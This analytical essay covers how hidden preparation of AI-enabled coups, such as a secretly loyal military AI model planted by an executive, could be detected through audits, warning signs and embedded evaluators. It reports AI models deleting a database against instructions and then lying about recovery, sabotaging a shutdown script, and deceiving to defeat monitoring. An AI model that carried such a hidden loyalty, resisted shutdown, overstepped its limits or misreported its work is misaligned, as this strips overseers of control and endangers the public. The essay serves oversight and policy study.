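The European Court of Human Rights' *Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) extended the principle to a defendant with more evidence against him. Şaban Yasak had supervised student houses for the movement in the city of Çorum, and witnesses said he used a code name. He had also worked for a company linked to the movement, deposited 2,000 lira in its bank, and telephoned other suspects. A Turkish court sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison. The European Court ruled in his favour by 11 votes to 6 on 5 May 2026, according to *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) by the European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA), which had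 intervened in the case.

The evidence against Yasak ended in 2014, at least a year and a half before the coup attempt and before any court had called the movement a terrorist organisation. The European Court of Human Rights said that the Turkish courts had to establish what Yasak himself knew and intended when he acted. It did not rule out using a later designation to support a conviction for earlier acts. The Turkish government argued that someone of his rank could have foreseen that the movement had armed cells in the military. The European court wanted concrete evidence of a link between him and those cells, or of his knowledge of their purpose, and the Turkish judges had not looked for any.

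The court also accepted that judges may infer membership of a secret organisation from circumstantial evidence, since confessions are rare. But they may not list a defendant's lawful activities and then assert that he must have had criminal intent. Turkey's government conceded at the hearing that none of Yasak's acts was illegal in itself.

Six judges disagreed about Article 7. *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (Yeşil, 2026) reports that one of them, Úna Ní Raifeartaigh, argued that whether the evidence proves intent is a question about the right to a fair trial. She has a point, because the Turkish statute did require intent and courts misapplied it. But if courts can presume the intent that a statute requires, people can no longer tell from the statute what will make them criminals.

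Investigators looking into a secretly loyal model could easily repeat Turkey's mistake. Hundreds of engineers might have handled the data that made the model loyal, used the same private chat group, or been promoted by the executive who planted the loyalty. Most would have known nothing about it. Under the reasoning in *Yasak*, prosecutors would have to show what each engineer knew when they did the work. That rule would do little to protect the executive, since his own written instructions might prove what he knew.

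Governments can also use these offences against their critics. In 2022, a Turkish court sentenced the philanthropist Osman Kavala to life in prison for attempting to overthrow the government during protests in 2013. The European Court of Human Rights has since ordered Turkey to release him and quash the conviction, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Türkiye*.

### Duties to disclose before any crime

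A government can avoid having to prove intent by making AI companies disclose risks and submit to audits, whether or not anyone is plotting. Three American states have passed such laws for the largest developers, broadly those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
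| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit |

None of the three specifically requires a company to look for secret loyalties. California's law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. A bloodless coup might cause neither. However, a company must report a model that deceives it to defeat its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A secretly loyal model that cheated on safety tests could fall under this rule once somebody at the company noticed, but the executive is unlikely to report it while he is the only person who knows.

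California's law also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models. An executive who approved a reassuring report while hiding a model's dangerous loyalty might put the company in breach, and prosecutors would not have to prove that he planned a coup. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered. The law's whistleblower protection is probably more useful, because an employee whose job involves assessing these risks can tell the state about a serious danger instead of reporting it to the executive responsible.

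New York's law largely follows California's, so it would cover a concealed loyalty in the same limited circumstances. The company would have to report sooner, within 72 hours, but the shorter deadline makes no difference if nobody has discovered the loyalty.

Illinois's law has the best chance of exposing a secret loyalty, because it does not rely entirely on the company to come forward. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Whether the audits could uncover a secret loyalty will depend on what the auditors examine. If they only check that the company follows its own published framework, they could approve every document without testing whom the model obeys. To have a realistic chance, they would need access to the training data and to the executive's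 instructions to his AI agents.

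## Why the usual warning signs miss hidden preparation

Independent audits of AI developers have barely begun, but researchers have spent years monitoring countries for signs of a power grab. They score institutions annually to detect gradual capture, and they estimate where a coup is most likely. Intelligence services look for signs that a coup is about to start, such as troop movements. These methods all work best when the people seizing power have to do something others can see.

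### How researchers score gradual capture

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, rates almost every country each year. Some facts are easy to check, such as whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the government. Whether it does so is a matter of judgement, so V-Dem typically asks five experts on the country. It estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is, partly by comparing the experts' answers about the same countries and about invented examples. It then combines the answers into a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

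V-Dem builds its index of judicial constraints from five ratings: whether the executive respects the constitution, whether it complies with the high court and with the judiciary in general, and how independent the high court and the lower courts are. The legislative index covers the role of opposition parties, whether legislators question officials and investigate the executive in practice, and whether other bodies oversee the executive. For the media, experts rate government censorship, harassment of journalists and self-censorship, among other things.

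A small change in these ratings may be noise. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for falls of more than 0.01 a year on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy, and counts a decline only if the falls add up to more than 0.1 within several years. A country that lost 0.03 a year would qualify in the fourth year, and its decline would then be dated from the first. The rule prevents false alarms, but it can take years to confirm even a decline that is happening entirely in public. By this rule, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025.

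The largest fall that year was in the United States. V-Dem lowered the country's score on a broader index, which also covers civil liberties and checks on the executive, from 0.75 to 0.57 (the range for the 2025 figure is 0.51 to 0.62). The score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 because the experts judged that Congress had become unlikely to question or investigate the executive. People can dispute that judgement, but it concerns public events, such as the administration cancelling spending that Congress had approved.

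A secret loyalty in an army's AI systems would not change these ratings while it was unused. The president would still obey court rulings, committees would still question ministers, and newspapers would still criticise the government. In the Project Prometheus scenario, the ratings might fall when the government gave Reeves his broad powers, but they would not fall further when he ordered the secret loyalties or when the armed forces deployed his systems. Steady ratings are therefore not evidence against a plot, because they would be the same with or without one.

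V-Dem does register sudden seizures of power, but only afterwards, because its scores describe the situation on 31 December. Only six one-year falls since 2000 have been larger than the American one. Nord and colleagues attribute all six to coups, including two in Thailand and one by Tunisia's sitting president.

### How researchers forecast coups

Coup forecasters look for conditions that have preceded coups. Researchers have proposed hundreds of causes, according to *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026). In *Political Fragility*, a 2024 working paper from the International Monetary Fund, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on 55 measures for 192 countries between 1970 and 2019. There were 293 coups and failed attempts in that period, an average of about one per country every 38 years.

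Past coups are among the strongest predictors of another coup. A country's estimated risk drops substantially only after about 23 years without one, and three or more coups in its history raise the risk significantly. Low income also raises the risk, but above roughly $2,500 per person, higher income does not lower the estimate further. Autocratic government, inequality, a young population and weak rule of law also tend to raise the risk. Slow growth, high food prices and political instability add to it, mostly in countries that already have these weaknesses.

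Cebotari and colleagues then tested the model on coups from 2020 onwards, which were not in its training data. Of the ten countries that had one, all but Myanmar were among the 25 that the model rated most at risk. They also report an AUC of 0.878, which means that, given a random case with a coup and a random case without one, the model would rate the coup case as riskier about 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

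That is a good result, but it doesn't show how often a warning is right. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d’etat in 2017* (2017) recommends a measure that accounts for how often warnings are right, because fewer than 4 percent of country-years see a coup attempt. Of the top 25 countries on the International Monetary Fund list, nine had a coup over roughly three years, so 36 percent of the warnings were right.

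### A risky country is not a plot

These percentages describe countries rather than individual plots. Cebotari and colleagues used Powell and Thyne's coup data, which leave out plots that never reached an attempt. They say their model picks up lasting differences between countries more than changes over time, and they don't try to predict what triggers a coup. In one of their examples, the dismissal of the head of Niger's presidential guard reportedly set off the 2023 coup. Unwelcome transfers similarly prompted the plotters in Syria and South Korea, and no economic statistic would have shown that those transfers were coming.

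In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) acknowledged that they could not measure the idiosyncrasies "behind the White House or Kremlin walls". Their highest estimate of coup risk for any country that year was 12 percent, for Burundi. The United States ranked 103rd out of 161, at about 2 percent. They thought this might seem high and attributed it to infant mortality, which is higher in the United States than in other developed countries. Infant mortality may be a reasonable sign of a weak state, but it doesn't indicate whether anyone in Washington is planning a coup.

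Wealthy democracies look nearly safe in all such models. In the International Monetary Fund study, the average probability of at least one coup was 28 percent for countries in the poorest fifth and under 5 percent for those in the richest. Economic and political shocks also barely changed the estimate for countries with strong institutions, so a forecast for a rich democracy would hardly move even during a serious crisis. These estimates are based on decades in which anyone who wanted to seize such a country needed willing soldiers. If AI systems took over the soldiers' work, that record would be a much poorer guide to the risk.

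LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes a student project whose models covered 150 countries but gave no warning of the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 or the storming of Brazil's government buildings in 2023. The paper calls the method "a screening tool rather than a forecast". It suggests comparing each country's risk with its own past as well as with other countries, which could help to identify a stable country that is suddenly in trouble. Neither comparison would reveal hidden preparation, because it does not change the national statistics they use.

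More up-to-date information could improve the timing of forecasts. *Predicting coups in real time* proposes a model for African Union states that draws on GDELT, a database of events in the news. This should help with unrest that journalists are reporting, but not with a plot they don't know about. Human forecasters can also take rumours into account. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, 95 forecasters put the chance of a successful coup anywhere on the continent within six months at 28 percent. Soldiers then took power in Madagascar. One outcome can't show that 28 percent was wrong, but a forecast for the whole continent would have been of very little use to Madagascar's government.

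### The last few hours

Shortly before a coup, human plotters have to gather people and pass on orders, and somebody often notices, as Turkish intelligence did in 2016 and Egypt's palace did in 1952. Typical signs are missing officers, troops leaving barracks when no exercise is due, roadblocks and dead telephone lines. Rebels have also often seized broadcasting stations, as Ward and Beger point out, but by then the coup is under way. A few hours' notice helped the government in Turkey, but Egypt's commanders also had some notice and still lost.

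Activation through software could remove most of these signs. Reeves's robots are already in service, so he does not have to recruit anyone or call officers away from their posts. His order is hidden among the huge number of messages that an army's systems exchange every day, and the first visible sign may be the robots moving. If they start 20 kilometres from the parliament building, ground vehicles travelling at 40 kilometres an hour arrive in half an hour, and drones flying at 120 kilometres an hour arrive in ten minutes. In that time, officials would have to notice the movement, rule out an exercise or a malfunction, find someone with the authority to respond, and reach forces that still obey the government. If the army relies on AI from the same supplier to watch for unusual movements, there may be no alarm.

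Some activations involve no troop movements. A provider could disable a ministry's systems, or a hacker could make an AI adviser tell officers that a coup has already succeeded. The only early sign may be a failed service or a strange answer, and ordinary faults cause both far more often than plots do. Superiors would soon ignore an official who treated every such failure as the start of a coup.

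The warning time would not always be so short. Someone who controlled only a few machines would still need people to occupy buildings and detain ministers. An army could also keep its robots unarmed until a human quartermaster issued ammunition, which would restore some of the delay and involve at least one person who might ask questions.

### What each kind of evidence can detect

| Pattern | Institutional change | Structural risk | Mobilisation |
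|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual capture | Detects it, though confirmation may take years | Little help, since the models predict coups | None to detect |
| Coup without long preparation | Registers it afterwards | Identifies risky countries but not dates, and rates wealthy democracies as nearly safe | Often gives hours of warning |
| Hidden preparation, then activation | Usually flat until activation | The same whether or not there is a plot | Nothing during preparation, then hours for a human network or perhaps minutes for software |

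The last row has the weakest evidence in every column, and combining the three methods would not help much. An analyst who saw steady institutions, a low coup forecast and quiet barracks would reasonably conclude that a country was safe. But a wealthy democracy whose robot army had secret loyalties could show all three signs until the coup began.

### Does hidden preparation leave a trace?

A critic could reply that this account is too simple, because people who accumulate control for years nearly always disturb the institutions around them by arranging promotions, removing rivals and silencing anyone who asks questions.

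Turkey is the best example of this. Gülen's followers in the police and judiciary forged evidence, jailed officers and arrested journalists such as Ahmet Şık. V-Dem's experts rate the independence of courts and the harassment of journalists, so the network's actions could have lowered Turkey's scores years before the 2016 coup attempt. But the scores don't show who caused a decline, and Erdoğan was concentrating power in the same period, so anyone watching them fall would naturally have blamed the government. The hidden officers in the armed forces, who mattered most in the coup attempt, had left the experts much less evidence.

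The coup forecasts for Turkey support the same conclusion. When Ward and Beger ran their models on data from before the coup attempt, Turkey was not a high risk for 2015, but for 2016 it rose to 26th out of 161 countries, and to 11th for a failed attempt. This was a success for the method, though 25 countries still ranked higher. The models contain no measure of secret networks, so the rise must have come from changes in public data.

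The older cases support the critic less. Hanahoe distorted promotions throughout the South Korean army, and the officers who lost out knew that something was wrong, but V-Dem's judicial and legislative indices don't cover military promotions. In Egypt, the visible signs of the Free Officers' preparation were leaflets and a contested election at an officers' club. In Libya, the king's intelligence services noticed Gaddafi's political activity but dismissed it, and there were few other signs.

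In all these cases the authorities had some hint before the end, so the critic is right that long preparation usually leaves some trace. But Turkey is the only case in which the network clearly damaged the courts and the press, which are the institutions that researchers score. Elsewhere the evidence was in promotion lists, leaflets and intelligence files. Networks that never acted may have left even fewer traces.

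An executive who trained a secret loyalty into an AI model might leave even less for V-Dem's experts to rate, because he would not need to rig army promotions or pressure judges. Most of the traces would be in his company's training data, access logs and messages, which national statistics and expert ratings of states do not cover.

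## Warning signs that fit hidden preparation, and their errors

Searching a company's access logs or an army's promotion lists for a hidden plot requires knowing what to look for. After the Second World War, American intelligence analysts developed a method called indications and warning for this kind of problem. They list in advance the steps an opponent would have to take before attacking, watch for those steps, and plan a response to each.

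*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) explains that analysts used the method during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and equipment build-ups. An indicator is something the opponent might do in preparation, and an indication is evidence that the opponent is doing it. For example, analysts might list new fuel depots near a border as an indicator, and a satellite photograph of the depots would be an indication. The list is useful because an army can't invade without fuel, whatever its government says about its intentions.

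Writing the list beforehand also protects analysts from hindsight bias. Anyone who searches decades of speeches after an event can probably find one that fits, as Turkish prosecutors did with a 1980 speech they attributed to Gülen.

### Watching AI models for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They applied the method to loss of control, in which an AI system goes beyond its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the harm. They drew on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025, and on two crisis simulations.

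They propose seven indicators, all of them things a model might do:

- scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that looked right in training but turns out to be wrong elsewhere
- drifting gradually away from safe behaviour

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report indications of all seven. In 2025, for example, a coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operator that recovery was impossible. In an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs.

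The think tank also proposes six warning levels. At level 0 nobody has seen any indications, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products that people use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several products. At level 4 incidents are widespread and have caused measurable harm, and at level 5 the means of control have failed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They warn that control might fail in ways nobody has thought of, that models may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI systems may act too fast for people to respond.

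### Adapting the list to a human plotter

Levels on the think tank's scale rise as incidents accumulate, but control produces no incidents until someone uses it. An army's AI systems could have a secret loyalty for years while working normally, then go straight from level 0 to level 5 on the day of activation.

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index of power in the AI industry that has a similar gap. The paper distinguishes the power someone exercises from the capacities they have whether or not they use them. By design, the index covers only exercised power, so it would leave out latent control.

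A list for human plotters therefore has to cover people and records as well as models, because a plotter also works through permissions, contracts and appointments. The warning must also reach someone other than the plotter. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want their levels to help technical staff and executives agree on how to respond, but that doesn't help if the executive is the suspect. False alarms also do more harm when the suspect is a person. A company can withdraw a suspect model, test it and put it back into service, but a wrongly accused person may lose a career or go to prison.

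### Six signs

Anyone who wants latent control must build it, keep it, get it into important places, and prevent other people from examining or replacing it. The signs in the table follow from these needs.

| Sign | Who could see it | Innocent explanation | Do other power grabs produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained changes or missing logs in a model's training | The developer's engineers and security staff; evaluators with inside access | Hurried work, failed training runs, deleted files | Rarely |
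| Access beyond a person's duties that goes unused | Staff who manage accounts and permissions | Permissions left over from an earlier job; emergency accounts | A quick coup might, but only briefly before using the access |
| Statistical oddities in selection or procurement | Personnel offices, examination boards, spending auditors, journalists | Merit, shared schooling, or one supplier being better | Gradual capture often does |
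| Resistance to inspection or to a second supplier | Customers, regulators, rival suppliers | Trade secrets, security, cost | Gradual capture often does |
| Removal of independent checkers | Colleagues, legislators, the press | Budget cuts, automation, poor performance | Gradual capture typically does; a quick coup may do so at the last moment |
| Behaviour that differs by principal in matched tests | Evaluators, customers, outside researchers | Accidental bias from training data | Rarely |

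**Training records.** A planted loyalty has to enter a model through its data, its code or a direct change to its numerical weights. If a developer records a fingerprint of every file (a short code that changes whenever the file does), its staff can check that the files used in training are the ones the company approved. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list unlogged model changes as evidence that a model is drifting. A gap in the records is more worrying if nobody can say who asked for the change and the affected model reached customers. This sign is probably weak at present because, as Forethought noted, leading developers probably don't track all their training data, so even honest companies are likely to have gaps.

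**Unused access.** An account with powerful permissions and no activity can be a warning sign, though security staff usually look for unusual activity. Volt Typhoon's hackers held working passwords for years and did little with them. Within a company, the equivalent might be a finance manager who can change the standing instructions of models that serve the defence ministry, but never has. Staff can find such accounts by comparing each person's permissions with their duties and checking when the person last used those permissions. Most of the unused permissions will be left over from previous jobs, and the company can remove them.

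**Selection and procurement.** Hanahoe's members won too many of the best posts in South Korea's army, and 350 people had perfect scores in one section of a Turkish civil service examination. In procurement, a ministry might repeatedly write requirements that only one supplier can meet, or keep waiving its security checks for the same company. Investigators can easily mistake luck for such a pattern. Suppose they sort an army's senior officers by characteristics such as home town, school and regiment, and each grouping has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking suspicious by luck. If they try 500 groupings, they have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one suspicious pattern even if nothing is wrong. They should decide which groupings to test before they look at the data.

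**Resistance.** A supplier might refuse to let outsiders examine its model, or object when a ministry wants to practise switching to a competitor. Honest companies also refuse inspections. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence of hidden preparation when the inspectors have offered to work on the company's premises and keep its secrets. Some leading developers now accept inspectors on roughly those terms, which makes refusals by others harder to justify.

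**Removal of checkers.** In the Project Prometheus scenario, Reeves replaces the human researchers who could have noticed his plan. President Park moved Kang Chung-sung to another post shortly after Kang's investigators uncovered Hanahoe. But AI companies also replace human reviewers with AI agents because the agents are cheaper and faster, so the loss of a few reviewers is weak evidence of hidden preparation by itself. It is more suspicious if someone loses a post soon after asking about a particular model or person.

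**Matched tests.** Auditors can give a model pairs of tasks that are identical except for the person who benefits. They might ask it to review the same suspicious payments twice, once under the chief executive's name and once under a stranger's. Suppose it objects to 90 percent of the stranger's payments and 80 percent of the chief executive's. With 20 pairs, chance could easily explain the gap, but with 500 it almost certainly could not. Finke and Casper found that some models already favour their makers slightly, perhaps by accident. Deference to an obscure official would be harder to explain as an accident, because the training data probably contain little about him.

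Favoured suppliers, loyal appointees and the dismissal of people responsible for oversight also occur in gradual capture, so they do not show that anyone is preparing for sudden activation. Gaps in training records, unused permissions and favouritism in matched tests fit hidden preparation better. Someone who takes power openly in small steps does not need them, and someone who plans a coup within weeks may not have time to produce them. Outsiders can usually see only the less specific signs, because the company holds the training records and permissions.

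### The weeks before an audit

These signs deserve the most attention in the weeks before an audit, a purge or the replacement of a model, because a plotter who expects to lose control has a reason to act early. The conspirators in Egypt and Turkey acted early for this reason.

Suppose that half of all activations happen in the four weeks before an annual audit. An activation would be 12 times as likely in each of those weeks as in any other week of the year. Nobody knows the true share, but it does not have to be that large to justify moving staff from routine monitoring to those weeks.

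Innocent oddities also become more common at such times. Engineers tidy up their files, managers ask for a delay because they are busy, and people who fear criticism become defensive. If such oddities were three times as common as usual, each would be weaker evidence, but in the example above it would still be about four times as likely as in an ordinary week to mean that activation was close. Investigators can reduce false alarms by comparing an organisation's behaviour with how it behaved before earlier audits, rather than in an ordinary month.

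They will also need records from before the announcement. An auditor could copy the training logs and the list of permissions before announcing the audit, then look for changes. Before a model is replaced, evaluators could run the same matched tests on the old and new models and investigate any favouritism that appears in both.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good sign will usually be a false alarm if plots are rare. How often it is right depends on the base rate, which means how common plots are before anyone looks at the evidence. Let p be that probability, s the share of real plots that show the sign, and f the share of innocent organisations that show it. The probability of a plot, given the sign, is:

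P(plot | sign) = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 organisations hides a plot, and that a warning sign appears in 80 percent of those organisations and 5 percent of innocent ones. Out of 100,000 organisations, 100 hide a plot, and 80 of them show the sign. Of the 99,900 innocent organisations, 4,995 also show it. An organisation that shows the sign therefore has a 1.6 percent chance of hiding a plot (80 out of 5,075), up from 0.1 percent.

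A second sign that is equally good and independent of the first greatly raises the probability that a case is real. Both signs appear in 64 of the real cases and about 250 of the innocent ones, so the probability is about 20 percent. These results depend heavily on the base rate, as the table shows for signs of the same quality.

| Base rate | One sign | Two independent signs | Three independent signs |
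|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% | 98% |

The base rate of hidden plots is unknown because there are too few leading AI developers to estimate it from, and the historical record leaves out networks that never acted. An analyst who thinks plots are ten times as common as a colleague does may read the same two signs as strong evidence of a plot, while the colleague reads them as a probable false alarm.

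Reducing false alarms often helps more than finding further signs. Suppose investigators ask for an explanation and check it, and this clears nine out of ten innocent organisations but no guilty ones. One sign would then raise the probability of a plot to 14 percent instead of 1.6 percent. Better records have a similar effect. If 30 percent of honest developers have gaps in their training logs, a gap raises the probability of a plot only from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. If better record-keeping cut that share to 1 percent, a gap would raise the probability to 7 percent.

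### Signs with a common cause

The 20 percent figure is correct only if the signs are independent, which they often aren't. A company worried about industrial espionage may restrict access to its training logs, refuse inspectors and dismiss contractors who used to check its work. An outsider would count three warning signs, but all three have the same innocent cause.

Suppose that 60 percent of the innocent organisations with one sign also have the second, instead of 5 percent. Both signs then appear in 3 percent of innocent organisations instead of 0.25 percent. If the signs are still independent in real cases, the probability of a plot given both signs falls from 20 percent to 2.1 percent. That is only half a percentage point higher than the 1.6 percent from the first sign alone.

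Before combining two signs, an analyst should ask whether one innocent event could have produced both. Several complaints from one department, for example, may all come from a single quarrel. Signs from different records and different people are more likely to be independent. Favouritism in a matched test and an idle account with access to weapons systems probably have separate causes, unless somebody is planning to use both.

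### Turkey's FETÖ-Meter

Turkey's navy built a scoring system that made these mistakes on a large scale. After the 2016 coup attempt, officials had to decide which officers secretly belonged to the Gülen movement, which the government calls FETÖ. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) describes the FETÖ-Meter, a spreadsheet-based algorithm designed by Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı. A navy unit began running it in September 2016 and profiled at least 810,000 people. The unit collected data from 16 ministries and 25 other institutions, including 19 million lines of banking records, and processed the phone and internet records of about a million numbers.

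The version that the journalist Nedim Şener published in 2018 has 58 main criteria and more than 200 subsidiary ones. A score below 1 meant monitoring, and a score from 1 to 2 meant a thorough investigation. From 2 to 3 the officer faced suspension or dismissal, and at 3 or above dismissal was compulsory. Some of the points were:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading the ByLock messaging app | 4.0 |
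| Having a relative whom an emergency decree had dismissed | 0.05–2.5 |
| Having a relative with an account at the movement's bank | 0.001–1.0 |
| Studying at the academy for general staff officers | 0.15–0.7 |
| High marks from superiors | 0.2–0.6 |
| Serving as an aide or chief of staff to a senior commander | 0.1–0.4 |
| Early promotion | 0.1–0.3 |
| A post with NATO or elsewhere abroad | 0.1–0.3 |
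| High grades at graduation | 0.1–0.2 |
| Marrying after a very short engagement or none | 0.05 |

Yaycı used the same method as indications and warning, because many of his criteria follow from what a hidden network needs. Members of the movement had obtained examination questions in advance, and the personal aides of Turkey's top commanders took part in the coup attempt, so it was reasonable to ask whether a network had helped certain officers get good grades and sensitive posts.

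But good officers also get good grades and sensitive posts. If the points simply add up, an officer with the maximum for grades, early promotion, superiors' marks, general staff training, service as an aide and a post abroad scores 2.5, which is enough for dismissal without any evidence of contact with the movement. These criteria are strongly correlated, since ability leads to good grades, which help with promotion, which leads to posts abroad. The system therefore counted ability, an innocent cause, six times. It could also count one relative's membership in the movement several times, if that relative had an account at its bank, worked for one of its companies and later lost a government job.

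Babacan reported in *Software to identify Gülenists within the military* that a military scoring program counted both disciplinary notes and suspiciously rapid promotion against officers, so a bad record did not protect them either. Şener wrote that it was almost impossible to score zero on the FETÖ-Meter, and that people who did could still be investigated. Signs that nearly everyone shows can't distinguish plotters from other people.

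Daily Sabah (2018), a pro-government newspaper, presented the system as a success that had helped the military find infiltrators. According to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish navy algorithm detects 4,500 allegedly Gülen-linked officers among 800,000 profiled*, Yaycı examined about 800,000 people, including spouses and children, and identified some 4,500 navy officers as Gülen-linked. The center is run by Turkish exiles, but its numbers are close to those of Turkey's state news agency. The figures don't show how many of these officers really belonged to the movement.

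Turkut and Yıldız interviewed only ten former members of the armed forces, all of whom had strong reasons to criticise the system. Their description of the criteria is better supported, because Yaycı confirmed that the published list was genuine. They also report that he chose the unit's staff personally. Some of the staff had been defendants in the Ergenekon and Sledgehammer cases, which the movement's followers had built on forged evidence. These officers knew from experience what the movement could do, but they were unlikely to judge their colleagues neutrally.

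Scores fed directly into decisions about people's careers, and Turkut and Yıldız found no legal basis for the profiling. Statewatch (2024), the civil liberties group that published their study, later took the issue to a United Nations review of Turkey's human rights record. A safer system would have treated a high score only as a reason to look for direct evidence, such as instructions from one of the movement's secret "imams".

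For an AI company, this means examining the model and its records before drawing conclusions about employees. Kim and colleagues warn that badly built composite scores invite simplistic conclusions, citing guidance from the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries). The guidance recommends studying how the measures relate to one another before weighting them, then checking how much the result depends on the weights.

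### Who could watch from inside

Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They should be much more likely than anyone without inside access to notice missing training logs or the removal of a checker.

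Apollo Research made the case for such access two weeks earlier. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model just before release misses dangers that arise earlier, during training or internal use, when a model might, for example, tamper with its successor. Outsiders also can't judge a company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Both points apply equally to a loyalty that a person has planted in a model.

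Giving evaluators access does not guarantee that the public will learn what they find. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of AI research, though METR could still say so and describe in general terms what was missing.

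The evaluators have disagreed with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it considered it plausible, contrary to Anthropic's assessment, that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI has given its evaluators narrower tasks. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing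 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Neither Apollo nor Transluce is looking for a human plotter in its study. Apollo might still find a planted loyalty if the secretly loyal model tampered with its successor, because the team is looking for that behaviour. Transluce could point out that OpenAI's tests never compare how a model treats different people. But a study of model behaviour will not reveal that a manager has unused access to a customer's systems. Six weeks or four months is also a short time to observe control that may go unused for years.

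Earlier reviews relied heavily on what the company chose to provide. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk using drafts and other material that Anthropic shared, and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and conversation. That can work well if the company is honest and the danger comes from the model. But if the suspect is a senior executive, the evaluators need to be able to read the logs without asking that executive.

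Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given them. The essay appeared a month before the access began, and METR has since disagreed with Anthropic publicly, which suggests that its ties have not silenced it. The objection about revocable authority still applies, because a chief executive under suspicion might be able to send the evaluators away. But the evaluators would be free to say that they had left, and a government customer could treat their removal as a warning sign. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not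 amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

Even excellent evaluators inside AI companies would see only part of the evidence. They cannot examine an army's promotion lists or learn why a ministry keeps choosing the same supplier, and the government's auditors cannot read a developer's training logs. Different organisations may therefore hold two independent signs. A body that neither the company nor the ministry controls, such as a legislature's audit office, would have to receive reports of both signs to notice that they might concern the same person.
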